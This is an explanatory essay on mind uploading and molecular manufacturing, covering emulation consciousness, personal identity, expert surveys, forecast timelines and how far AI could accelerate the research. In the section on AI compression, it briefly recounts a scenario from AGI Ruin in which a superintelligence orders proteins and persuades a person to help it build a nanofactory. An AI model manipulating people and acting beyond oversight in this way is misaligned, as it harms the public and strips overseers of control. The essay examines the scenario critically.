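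Seth also sees a contradiction in hopes for mind uploading. He argues that if an emulation needs very fine biological detail, that suggests something other than computation matters. This doesn't follow, because the need for detail might mean only that the brain's computation is complicated. An engineer might need to copy a calculator's circuit in great detail to reproduce its answers, but the calculator would still be computing.

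Seth's broader case is suggestive, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires life. Keeping a body alive could explain why animals evolved feelings, even if feelings can exist without it. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If consciousness requires self-maintenance, for instance, a machine that rebuilt its own parts might meet that requirement. But an emulation on an ordinary computer would only simulate self-maintenance, so Seth's objection to it would still apply.

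### What behaviour and experiments could show

An accurate emulation of a conscious person would say that it was conscious, because it would reproduce the processes that make the person say so. Functionalists, supporters of IIT and biological naturalists can all expect the same words. Bayes' rule shows why those words can't decide between them:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | conscious) / P(report | not conscious)

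Here P means probability. If the emulation would give the same report whether or not it was conscious, the fraction equals one and the odds stay the same. The virtual fly that walked with a worm's wiring illustrated that behaviour alone can't even establish that a system has the right internal organisation. In principle, an enormous table listing a response to every possible history of inputs could behave just like a person. Kanai and Ma doubt that matching behaviour in this way would be enough for consciousness.

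Chalmers thinks someone might one day replace part of a living person's brain with a working substitute. If the substitute does exactly what the neurons did, the person will report that nothing has changed. Chalmers expects this report to persuade most people that the person's experience is intact, though he admits it would not be proof. However, the report should not change the odds that it is, because a person whose experience had faded would say the same thing.

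If the person did report a change, the substitute must have affected the brain differently from the original neurons. This would mean the substitute had failed to copy their function, but it wouldn't show that a perfect copy lacks experience. The experiment would therefore test the claim that only neurons can perform the functions of neurons. Repeated success with larger and larger replacements would seriously weaken that claim and one of Seth's main objections to uploading, which depends on it.

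Researchers can begin to study the same question without surgery. Seth describes measures of how well large-scale brain activity can be predicted without knowing the underlying details. If metabolic details did not improve the predictions, it would be more likely that a substitute could leave them out.

With a well-tested theory of consciousness, researchers could test whether an emulation was conscious instead of relying on what it said. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that no existing theory is good enough to justify trusting the result, and that a theory that worked for human brains might not work for machines. Researchers test these theories on people and other animals, whose brains are all made of living tissue. Such tests can show which patterns of brain activity accompany experience,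 but not whether the same patterns would be enough for experience in a computer.

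## Arguments over whether an upload would be the same person

Even if an emulation is conscious and remembers a particular person's life, that person may have died when the scan destroyed their brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that having the same functional organisation isn't enough to establish that the two are the same person. If a man called Dave had a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, the twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Dave and spared the twin, Dave would still be dead.

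### Qualitative and numerical identity

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) uses billiard balls to explain two meanings of "the same". Two white balls can be qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is numerically identical to the earlier white ball, meaning one and the same ball.

People who hope to survive by uploading care about numerical identity, which means being the same person and not just a similar one. Tests of an emulation's accuracy measure only qualitative similarity, so an upload could pass them all without being the person. Copying raises a further problem. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, and one thing can't be identical to two different things, so two distinct uploads of a person can't both be that person.

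### Theories of personal identity

**Psychological theories** go back to John Locke, who tied identity to memory. Taken literally, his view implies that nobody can forget anything they have done. Parfit revises the view by adding other connections, such as lasting beliefs and intentions that someone later carries out, and by linking them in chains. A woman of 60 may remember little of being 20, but each day of her life has many connections to the day before. Parfit calls this overlapping chain psychological continuity.

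Supporters of the psychological continuity view disagree about what must cause the continuity. The narrow version requires its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, so an upload could qualify. All versions also require that the continuity not branch into more than one person.

Brain and body theories hold that a person survives only if enough of their brain, or their living body, continues to exist. On these theories, an upload made by destroying the body would be someone new.

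**Soul and further-fact theories** hold that identity is something beyond physical and psychological continuity. A soul might or might not move to the computer, and the upload would claim to be the person either way. Parfit thinks that souls could have existed but that the evidence is against them. After surgeons disconnected the two halves of some patients' brains, the patients had two separate streams of thought, which is hard to explain if an indivisible soul carries a person's mental life.

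Parfit's own view is that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever causes them.

| View | Destructive scan, one copy | Scan that leaves the original alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, narrow | The person dies | The original is the person | Depends on whether it is still the same brain |
| Psychological, wide, without branching | The upload is the person | Strictly, neither is | The person survives |
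| Brain or body continuity | The person dies | The original is the person | Disputed |
| Soul or further fact | Nobody could tell | Presumably the original is the person | Nobody could tell |
| Parfit's view | About as good as survival | Both continue what matters | About as good as survival |

### A destructive scan with one copy

Parfit imagines a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. The information is sent by radio to Mars, where a machine builds an exact copy from new matter. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. People disagree about whether the traveller has survived the trip or died on Earth.

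Chalmers thinks uploading and teletransportation raise closely related questions if the upload is conscious, although uploading also replaces a living brain with a computer. Parfit, who discusses only teletransportation, defends it by comparing it to artificial eyes. If such eyes gave a blind person accurate visual experiences, they would be as good as normal sight, despite the unusual cause. He argues that the cause of someone's continuing memories and character matters just as little. The same reasoning would cover an upload. A critic could answer that the blind person clearly still exists after receiving the eyes, whereas people dispute whether the original person survives teletransportation or uploading.

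Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives a reason to think the cause matters to whether an upload is the same person. Ordinary objects last because their earlier states produce their later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. If one of Michelangelo's statues had crumbled and someone had reassembled the original matter in the same shape, the result would have been only a replica. Similarly, a scan passes on information about a brain, but the upload's first state comes from new hardware.

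Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) that uploading could work only if a mind is an abstract object, not a particular concrete thing. A novel is abstract in this sense because it survives the burning of the manuscript if another copy exists. An essay published by Carboncopies defends a similar view, that brains and computers can instantiate an identity but don't contain it. On this view, there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. It also follows from Parfit's discussion of abstract types that a person could no more cease to exist than the number nine could, which seems to leave out what people fear about death.

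Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, holds that uploading loses the particular instance of a person (the token) but keeps the type, and thinks that keeping the type may be worth losing the token. Someone could accept this view and still believe that the procedure would kill them.

### A scan that leaves the original alive

In Parfit's "Branch-Line Case", a new scanner records the traveller without destroying him. He walks out on Earth and learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. He talks by video to his replica on Mars. The replica promises to care for his family and finish his book, but this consoles him only a little.

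Chalmers describes a similar case in which Dave uploads and his body survives. He calls the two resulting people BioDave and DigiDave. They create a problem for the psychological view:

1. Both remember Dave's life and have his character, so both are psychologically continuous with him.
2. If psychological continuity were enough for identity, BioDave would be Dave, and so would DigiDave.
3. BioDave and DigiDave would then be the same person.
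4. But they are two people. If someone pinches BioDave, DigiDave feels nothing, and their thoughts soon differ.
5. Psychological continuity is therefore not enough for identity.

If Dave is uploaded and his original body survives, most people would say that the biological original, BioDave, is Dave and should keep his house and friends. Chalmers turns this into an argument against destructive uploading. If the upload, DigiDave, is not Dave while the original body lives, it is hard to see how destroying that body could make him Dave.

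One answer is to rule out branching. Another is the closest-continuer theory, on which Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, which is BioDave if he exists and otherwise DigiDave. Both answers are consistent, but they make survival depend on events elsewhere. Parfit supposes that the traveller's replica wakes on Mars and counts as the traveller because it is the only one. If scientists near Jupiter later made a second replica, the ban on branching would imply that the traveller had ceased to exist, although nobody on Mars would notice any change. With uploads this could happen often, because anyone who started a backup copy might end the existence of a person running on another computer.

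Branching is also a problem for brain theories. Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant half of his brain into each of his two identical brothers' bodies. People have survived with only half a working brain, so he would survive if just one transplant succeeded. If both succeed, he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" A brain theorist could say that survival requires more than half the brain, but then a difference of a few cells could determine whether Parfit lived or died.

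Parfit concludes that neither resulting person would be him, and that this hardly matters. He writes personal identity as a sum:

PI = R + U

Parfit treats personal identity as psychological continuity or connectedness with only one future person. Division removes this uniqueness but leaves the psychological relation intact. Since uniqueness depends only on whether someone else exists, Parfit thinks losing it can't be nearly as bad as death. He compares someone who dreads division to someone who refuses a drug that would double their remaining years. The difference is that, in division, the extra years would run at the same time as the others.

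Other philosophers have tried to allow branching without giving up identity. David Lewis proposed that two people share the body before it divides, so no single person becomes two. His proposal respects the rules of identity but implies that the number of people in a room today can depend on what a surgeon does next year. Parfit objects to the seemingly simpler view that the two later people are one person with two bodies. They could meet years later as strangers and play tennis, and it would be very odd to say that one person was playing against himself.

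Chalmers considers fission the optimist's best reply. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. This leaves legal questions open, such as whether DigiDave has an equal claim to Dave's property. Parfit similarly asks whether, if a criminal divides after receiving a twenty-year sentence, each successor should serve the full term or only ten years.

Parfit admits that his view is hard to believe in the Branch-Line Case. To make it easier, he compares the case to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half-hour before sleep. If losing half an hour in this way is not like dying, he argues, a brief overlap with a replica shouldn't be either. But the sleeper's brain, unlike the traveller's, wakes up the next morning, so the comparison will persuade only people who already think that keeping the same brain is unimportant.

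### Gradual replacement

Philosophers use gradual replacement to argue about both consciousness and identity. In Chalmers's argument about identity, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave seems to survive each replacement. If he does, he is still the same person after 100 months, when his whole brain has been replaced.

Someone could object that one of the steps kills Dave. But surgeons could make the steps smaller, until the objector would have to claim that replacing a single neuron is fatal. Alternatively, survival could come in degrees, so that Dave gradually ceases to exist. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might then be slowly killing them too.

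He next imagines speeding up the procedure from years to hours, then to seconds, and finally to an instant. If speed makes no difference, Dave also survives an instant destructive upload. This contradicts the argument from BioDave and DigiDave, so at least one of the two arguments is wrong.

Weber describes Keith Wiley and Randal Koene's argument that the speed of replacement can't affect whether the person survives. Replacing a brain's neurons at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days, and they see no plausible point at which speeding this up, even to instant replacement, would stop the person from surviving. Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects, since a car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but not if they replace them all at once.

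Weber explains the difference with a simple model. An object has 100 parts, and each new part needs three units of time to become an established part of the whole. After ten units, the share of established parts depends on the rate of replacement:

- 97 percent at one part per unit of time
- 85 percent at five parts
- 70 percent at ten parts

When an object is replaced instantly, nothing within the old object produces the next state. Weber concludes that a person can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan and copy.

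The model shows how speed could matter, but not how long a silicon neuron would need to become part of a brain. It also fits some procedures better than others. Chalmers describes one in which tiny devices learn to imitate neurons, then transfer the neurons' processing by radio to an outside computer. The resulting system is harder to regard as the same brain with new parts. Once the whole person runs as software, someone could copy it, and the branching problem would return.

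Schneider and Corabi, whose critique of uploading includes *Metaphysics of Uploading*, are less hopeful than Weber. They see considerable reason for pessimism about instant destructive uploading and think gradual destructive uploading raises exactly the same issues. If they are right, a slow procedure might not help the person survive and might only make the death harder to notice.

Whether an upload would be the same person may also have no definite answer. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, imagines a machine that replaces 30, 50 or 70 percent of someone's cells in one operation. Nobody could find the point where the original person stopped surviving, because everyone who woke up would believe that they had survived. Parfit compares the question to asking whether an audio system with half its components replaced is still the same system. Most people find this hard to accept about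 themselves, because it seems that they either will feel tomorrow's pain or won't. Parfit agrees that whether a creature is in pain is a real question, but thinks that it is sometimes not a real question whether the pain belongs to the same person.

Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. He would happily choose to have his neurons replaced gradually. Nobody has devices that could replace neurons one by one, and all present methods of mapping a whole brain destroy it.

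### Whether survival without identity is enough

Parfit's view seems to offer people who want to upload most of what they hope for. He argues that identity consists entirely of facts about physical and psychological continuity, so only those facts can matter. The philosopher Mark Johnston objects that, if physicalism is true, the same reasoning implies that nothing matters, because all facts would consist of facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves.

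Parfit replies that identity is more closely related to continuity than facts about a person are to the movements of particles. Anyone who knows the facts about continuity and understands the word "person" can work out the facts about identity, whereas nobody could work out the facts about a person just from the movements of particles and the meanings of words. This answers Johnston's comparison, but people who think identity is a further fact beyond continuity will still reject Parfit's starting point.

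Supporters of uploading think it is possible because they regard a person as a pattern that a computer could continue. But *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that their usual reason for wanting it, personal survival, makes sense only if identity is something more than a pattern. This dilemma is serious for someone whose only aim is to avoid death. It is less serious for someone who mainly wants their work and relationships to continue, since a replica could continue both.

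### Partial and generic copies

The thought experiments assume a perfect copy of one person, but the first emulations will probably be generic ones that combine data from many brains. Schons considers the flawless transfer of an individual's identity much more speculative. A generic emulation might be a conscious person, but no donor would survive as that person on any of the main theories. The donors could take little comfort from Parfit's view, since the emulation would probably have none of their memories.

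A harder case would be a scan of one person's brain with the gaps filled from other people's. Parfit suggests a rough minimum for survival on the psychological view. From one day to the next, a person must keep at least half as many direct psychological connections as nearly everyone normally keeps. If the normal number were 1,000, an upload would need at least 500. Someone could lose far more than half over several decades and still survive, because each day would remain strongly connected to the next. Nobody can yet apply this test to a scan, because nobody knows how many memories a given number of wrong synapses would destroy.

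Parfit thinks a person could survive complete amnesia if enough of their character and other mental features remained. If identity instead depends on having the same brain, a person might survive losing even those features, so a patient with severe brain damage could still be the same person, while a perfect upload would not be.

Parfit also argues that the value of partial survival depends on what is lost. He would welcome hypnosis that removed his laziness and fear of flying. He then imagines someone who lives for socialism and the music of Wagner fusing with a conservative who hates Wagner. The result would be "a tone-deaf floating voter", which the socialist might reasonably regard as nearly as bad as death. A faulty upload could be similarly bad if it kept thousands of trivial memories but lost the person's love for their children.

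The gaps would be largest in rebuilding a dead person from records. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent AI might get close by using writings, videos, brain scans and other people's testimony. Parfit's discussion of memory shows one problem. He imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later learns from a companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout, but the apparent memory comes from the companion's story. A person rebuilt from testimony would have many memories of this kind, even if they were all accurate.

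## Expert surveys, timelines and the record of past predictions

Surveys can show how experts divide over a question and whether a field has settled it. They are much weaker evidence about whether, or when, anyone will build a nanofactory or emulate a human brain. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody gets that feedback on forecasts about a technology that doesn't exist. The people who know most about such a technology also often study it because they think it could work.

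### Philosophers on uploading and survival

In late 2020, 1,785 academic philosophers completed a survey, about 23 percent of those contacted. Roughly 1,000 of them answered a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, and about 27 percent thought the person would survive. Opinion on teletransportation was much more evenly divided, with 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival.

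The greater pessimism about uploading may come more from doubts that a computer could have a mind than from doubts that a copy would be the same person. In the same survey, 67 percent thought there was no understanding in Searle's Chinese room, and only a third accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. About 44 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity, well above the share who thought people would survive uploading. Some of these philosophers may hold the narrow version of that view, which requires the brain to continue, or may doubt that an emulation would have a mind.

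The question didn't specify whether the replacement would be gradual or instant, or whether the emulation would be conscious, so an answer of "death" could mean several things. The organisers assigned it to only a sixth of the participants, and the other respondents chose to answer it. The organisers did not present majority opinion as a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers' views converge on the truth over time.

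### Neuroscientists on memory and preserved brains

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were drawn from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 from researchers with work presented at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory is mainly lasting changes in neuronal connections and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details".

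Fewer participants thought that anyone could read a memory from this structure. The researchers asked them to imagine a static snapshot of an entire brain, including its biomolecules, and very advanced science. Forty-six percent agreed that someone could then, in theory, read at least one non-trivial memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, and 32 percent disagreed. At least a quarter of the participants must therefore have accepted the claim about connections and synapses but not the claim that a memory could be read from a snapshot. When asked what else someone might need to read a memory, 47 percent chose recordings of changing brain activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

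The survey then turned to aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the combination of chemical fixation and cold storage described earlier, and told participants to assume that it had worked perfectly. The median estimates were:

- 41 percent that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories
- 40 percent that someone could in theory use it to make an emulation with the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, given activity recordings from other animals of the same species
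- 62 percent for such an emulation if the recordings came from the same animal

An emulation would presumably need far more of the stored information than decoding a few memories would, yet the first two medians are almost the same. The 41 percent figure is also a poor summary, because the answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. Memory specialists gave a median of 30 percent and the conference group 50 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants tended to expect other neuroscientists to give estimates similar to their own, so many may not have known how divided their field was.

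Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for brain preservation responded at a higher rate than others. Some participants described their answers as "wild speculation". The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists haven't agreed on what an emulation would need to copy, but much weaker evidence that the chance of success is 40 percent.

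### Specialists in digital minds

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, including professional forecasters and researchers on digital minds, AI and philosophy. The median participant gave an 88 percent chance that some brain simulation could in principle have subjective experiences, and a 70 percent chance for machine-learning systems, the kind behind current AI.

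The order changed when participants had to predict which kind of digital mind would come first. The median probability estimates were 50 percent for a machine-learning system, 15 percent for a brain simulation, and 20 percent for no digital mind ever. Participants pointed out that machine-learning systems already exist and attract far more money than brain simulation.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider such minds likely or important. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. One participant had been thinking mainly of machine learning until the question about brain simulations, and then wanted to raise their earlier estimate of the chance that digital minds are possible.

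### Dates for brain emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked participants when the first emulation of each of three species would exist. The table gives the median years by which participants were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that each would.

| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

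The dates for humans are especially rough because participants had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and ended at 2200, apart from "Never". The 90 percent confidence in a human emulation by 2200 also fits poorly with the 62 percent estimate above that an emulation was possible even in theory with a complete structural map and recordings from the same animal.

Schons is much more optimistic. If emulation first succeeds in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, Schons estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Costs could easily be ten times as high, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. Even on this forecast, the first human emulation could therefore arrive as late as the 2090s, and uploading a particular person would probably take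 longer. Much of the gap between the late 2040s and the neuroscientists' 2125 may come from funding, since Schons gives an optimistic timetable for a well-funded programme, while the neuroscientists had to guess whether anyone would pay for one.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote that scientists now consider human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. The article is not an independent estimate, because it describes the report that Schons led, and one of the report's authors works at the institute. Both the article and the report include a forecast that emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish will arrive within three to eight years.

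The neuroscientists' median date for the worm, 2045, is later than that, even though a worm has only about 300 neurons. The two forecasts may be compatible, because a crawling worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and researchers have recorded less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely.

Six researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute were more cautious when the institute asked them about uploading. Ila Fiete thought that transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible. Alan Jasanoff found it hard to imagine with present knowledge, but added "never say never". Davy Deng, who works on worm emulation, told an audience that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions the subject, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. The institute reports an estimate that just mapping a mouse brain will take another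 10 to 15 years. Four of the six respondents were students or postdoctoral researchers from two laboratories, so their answers illustrate the range of opinion but do not show how common each view is.

Public forecasters' estimates fall between those of Schons and the neuroscientists. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 173 forecasters gave an estimate of November 2073 for the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). On another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*, a group of 49 gave uploading a 1.5 percent chance within five years of human-level AI, with a range of 0.1 to 30 percent. Some forecasters on the site have good records on questions about the next year or two, but that accuracy may not extend to questions about the 2070s.

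### Dates for molecular manufacturing

Drexler's calculations concern what machines could do, so they are compatible with almost any date for building them. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a 2013 blog post, points out that the calculations would fit steady technological growth for a few more centuries, or much slower growth for thousands of years. Its author guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book. At a constant pace, the rest would take about 60 to 240 years.

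Open Philanthropy's 2015 review relied on interviews with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who advised the organisation. They generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix said that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. More than a decade has passed, but the forecast remains untested because the investment and agreement never came.

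In 2022 a researcher who had spent the equivalent of about nine months on the subject published more detailed guesses. They covered any nanoscale manufacturing system that could make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produce its own weight in products within about three days. The researcher gave a 20 to 70 percent chance that such a system was possible in principle and, if it was, estimated a median arrival date of 2110.

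The chance of arrival by 2040 was only 4 to 5 percent. Most of it came from cases in which transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrived first:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03

These are the chances that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, that the manufacturing technology was possible, and that AI would then bring it by 2040. The result depends heavily on the first number. Someone who gave transformative AI an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2040 would get 16 percent.

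Both sets of estimates predate CBN's experiments of 2025 and 2026. Drexler, Jones and Marblestone had all favoured starting with soft, biological materials, and the 2022 researcher also doubted that microscope-based methods were the best route. But that researcher said that if the technology proved easier than expected, surprisingly quick progress with these methods was perhaps the most likely reason. CBN has since made some progress of this kind, which is a reason to raise the estimates of what is possible in principle. It is a much weaker reason to expect a cheap factory sooner, because the experiments did not test cost or large-scale production.

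### Past predictions and their outcomes

The older forecasts can now be checked. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a 2022 blog post, Drexler predicted in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that molecular assemblers would exist in 30 years. Elon University records another of his predictions, from a 1993 Wired article, that electronic devices would shrink to the size of molecules around 2015 and "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". According to the Foresight Institute, Kurzweil forecast in 2005 that advanced nanotechnology would most likely debut in 2025.

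| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler: molecular assemblers | 1986 | 2016 | Missed |
| Drexler: molecular-scale computing devices | 1993 | About 2015 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: advanced nanotechnology | 2005 | 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: widespread manufacturing with nanotechnology | 2005 | Late 2020s | Not yet due, but no factory exists |
| Markram: detailed model of a human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
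| Sandberg and Bostrom: human brain emulation, if electrical models of neurons are enough | 2008 | Before 2050 | Not yet due |

Drexler was partly right about computers. Chips kept shrinking, and a phone sold in 2015 could calculate about as fast as one of the best supercomputers of 1993, but not as fast as a million of them. The Foresight Institute wonders whether atomically precise manufacturing always appears to be about 20 years away. The predicted dates have moved back more slowly than that. The predictions of 1986 and 1993 pointed to about 2015, while Kurzweil's of 2005 and the conditional one of 2015 pointed to about 2025.

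In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a human brain could be built within ten years, a prediction that failed. He had founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate brains in biological detail. In 2015 the project published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. The team had inferred the wiring from samples and general rules instead of tracing it.

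Markram also led the early years of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros. It ended in 2023 without producing the simulated human brain he had promoted. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey listed part of it among the projects that "ultimately failed to deliver on their ambitious goals", and others thought such disappointments had made funding harder to get.

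The 2008 roadmap has held up better, partly because Sandberg and Bostrom chose a distant date and made it depend on how much detail an emulation needs. They expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades before a human emulation. Schons gave almost the same dates 18 years later.

### What the missed dates imply

A missed date is evidence that a technology is impossible only to the extent that the technology would otherwise have arrived on time. Let *p* be the chance that it is possible, and *q* the chance that it would have arrived by the date if it were. After the date passes, the chance that it is possible falls to:

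*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a technology is possible, and the predicted date passes without it. If a possible technology would have had a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, the estimate that it is possible falls to 33 percent. If that chance was only 10 percent, the estimate falls to 47 percent.

For molecular manufacturing, *q* was probably low because hardly anyone was paying for the work. The US government planned to spend more than $1.5 billion on nanotechnology in 2015, but Open Philanthropy found no programme focused on atomically precise manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* argues that Drexler assumed some government could still run a project like the Manhattan Project. Private investors had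 little reason to fund the research, because it might take 10 to 20 years and competitors could use the first assemblers to make better ones.

Lack of money explains only part of the slow progress. Jones told Open Philanthropy that the main cause was the difficulty of the science, which may also have kept investors away. In a comment on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, someone with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy called building structures of more than 200 atoms one atom at a time "a dead end", because atoms stick, clump together and rearrange unpredictably. Another reader asked how anyone could tell a very difficult technology from an impossible one, since early experimenters would struggle with both. Testing the first commenter's claim would require a reliable structure of several hundred atoms, and CBN's X-shaped pattern contains only 18 placed carbon atoms.

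Few people have worked on brain emulation, too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that there are probably fewer than 5,000, even counting people in overlapping fields. But the Human Brain Project had a large budget and still fell far short, because nobody had the wiring maps and activity recordings that a faithful model needs. More money could have bought some of these measurements, but no method existed for others, such as recording every neuron in a mammal's brain.

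The record therefore gives little reason to think that either goal is impossible, but it does justify distrusting precise dates, especially from people trying to raise money for the work. Some current forecasts will be easier to check. Schons predicts a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish between 2029 and 2034. A US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram of one by 2033.

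## Evidence on how far advanced AI could shorten the work

Most of the later dates in the previous section are based on people continuing the research at about their present pace. Many forecasters expect AI to compress decades of this work into a few years. Whether AI can do this depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments.

### The argument for compression

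In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks such a system could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His main reason is that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and small groups often make them long after they become possible. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial DNA sequences called CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. With more good researchers, the field might have found this use sooner.

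Amodei doesn't expect 100 times faster thinking to make progress 100 times faster, since cells and animals still grow at their own speed. He also leaves mind uploading out of his 5-to-10-year forecast. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not in that time, even with very capable AI.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI can replace human researchers, the world could see a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Its reason is that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do has been growing hundreds of times faster than the number of human researchers, which rises by only a few percent a year.

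Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which describes a superintelligence that designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins then assemble into a simple nanofactory, which builds more advanced machines. Amodei's forecast needs experiments to go faster, but this scenario has very little room for failed experiments, so the AI must predict how its molecules will behave almost entirely by calculation.

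### Objections from chemistry and neuroscience

In the 2023 essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the blogger titotal doubts that an AI could skip the experiments. At the time, nobody had placed a pair of carbon atoms by mechanosynthesis, though theorists had studied the reaction for years. An AI would therefore have had almost no data to base its designs on.

Another essay by titotal, *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), explains why calculation can't easily fill the gap. The equations of quantum mechanics determine how atoms bond, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points along each axis, describing *n* electrons takes 10<sup>3*n*</sup> numbers. Ten electrons would need 10<sup>30</sup> numbers, and a single carbon atom has six electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, and only experiments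 show how accurate these are. In CBN's work on silicon, for example, two calculated bond strengths were too close to show which bond would break.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing have two good replies. CBN has now placed carbon pairs reliably, so the basic reaction is no longer hypothetical, and engineers can choose reactions in which one bond is much weaker than the other instead of relying on small differences in strength. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, adds that existing software "can easily model the required nanoscale machinery". That may be true of a gear turning, but ordinary simulations of this kind keep each molecule's bonds fixed, so they can't model the reactions that would build the gear. These simulations also didn't settle Jones's questions about friction and surfaces.

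In neuroscience, the objection is more about working with tissue than about computation. Schons expects AI to speed up some stages of brain emulation enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Chemistry and physics limit how quickly a brain can be preserved, stained and imaged. Much of the work also depends on practical skills that people learn over years in a laboratory. The team that recorded and then imaged the same zebrafish succeeded only after hundreds of attempts. Researchers may also find out halfway through that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, and have to prepare new tissue.

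### A calculation with a bottleneck

Suppose a research programme would normally take *T* years, and thinking makes up a share *s* of that time. If AI makes the thinking *a* times faster and the physical work *b* times faster, the programme takes:

*T* × [*s*/*a* + (1 − *s*)/*b*]

For a 30-year programme that is 60 percent thinking, with thinking 100 times faster and physical work twice as fast, this gives:

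30 × (0.6/100 + 0.4/2) = 0.18 + 6 ≈ 6.2 years

Physical work now takes 97 percent of the time. Even if thinking became instantaneous, the programme would still last six years, but doubling the speed of the physical work again would cut it to about 3.2 years. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. The table shows the result for other splits between thinking and physical work, with thinking always 100 times faster.

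| Share of thinking | Physical work at the same speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 years | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 60% | 12.2 years | 6.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 30% | 21.1 years | 10.6 years | 2.2 years |

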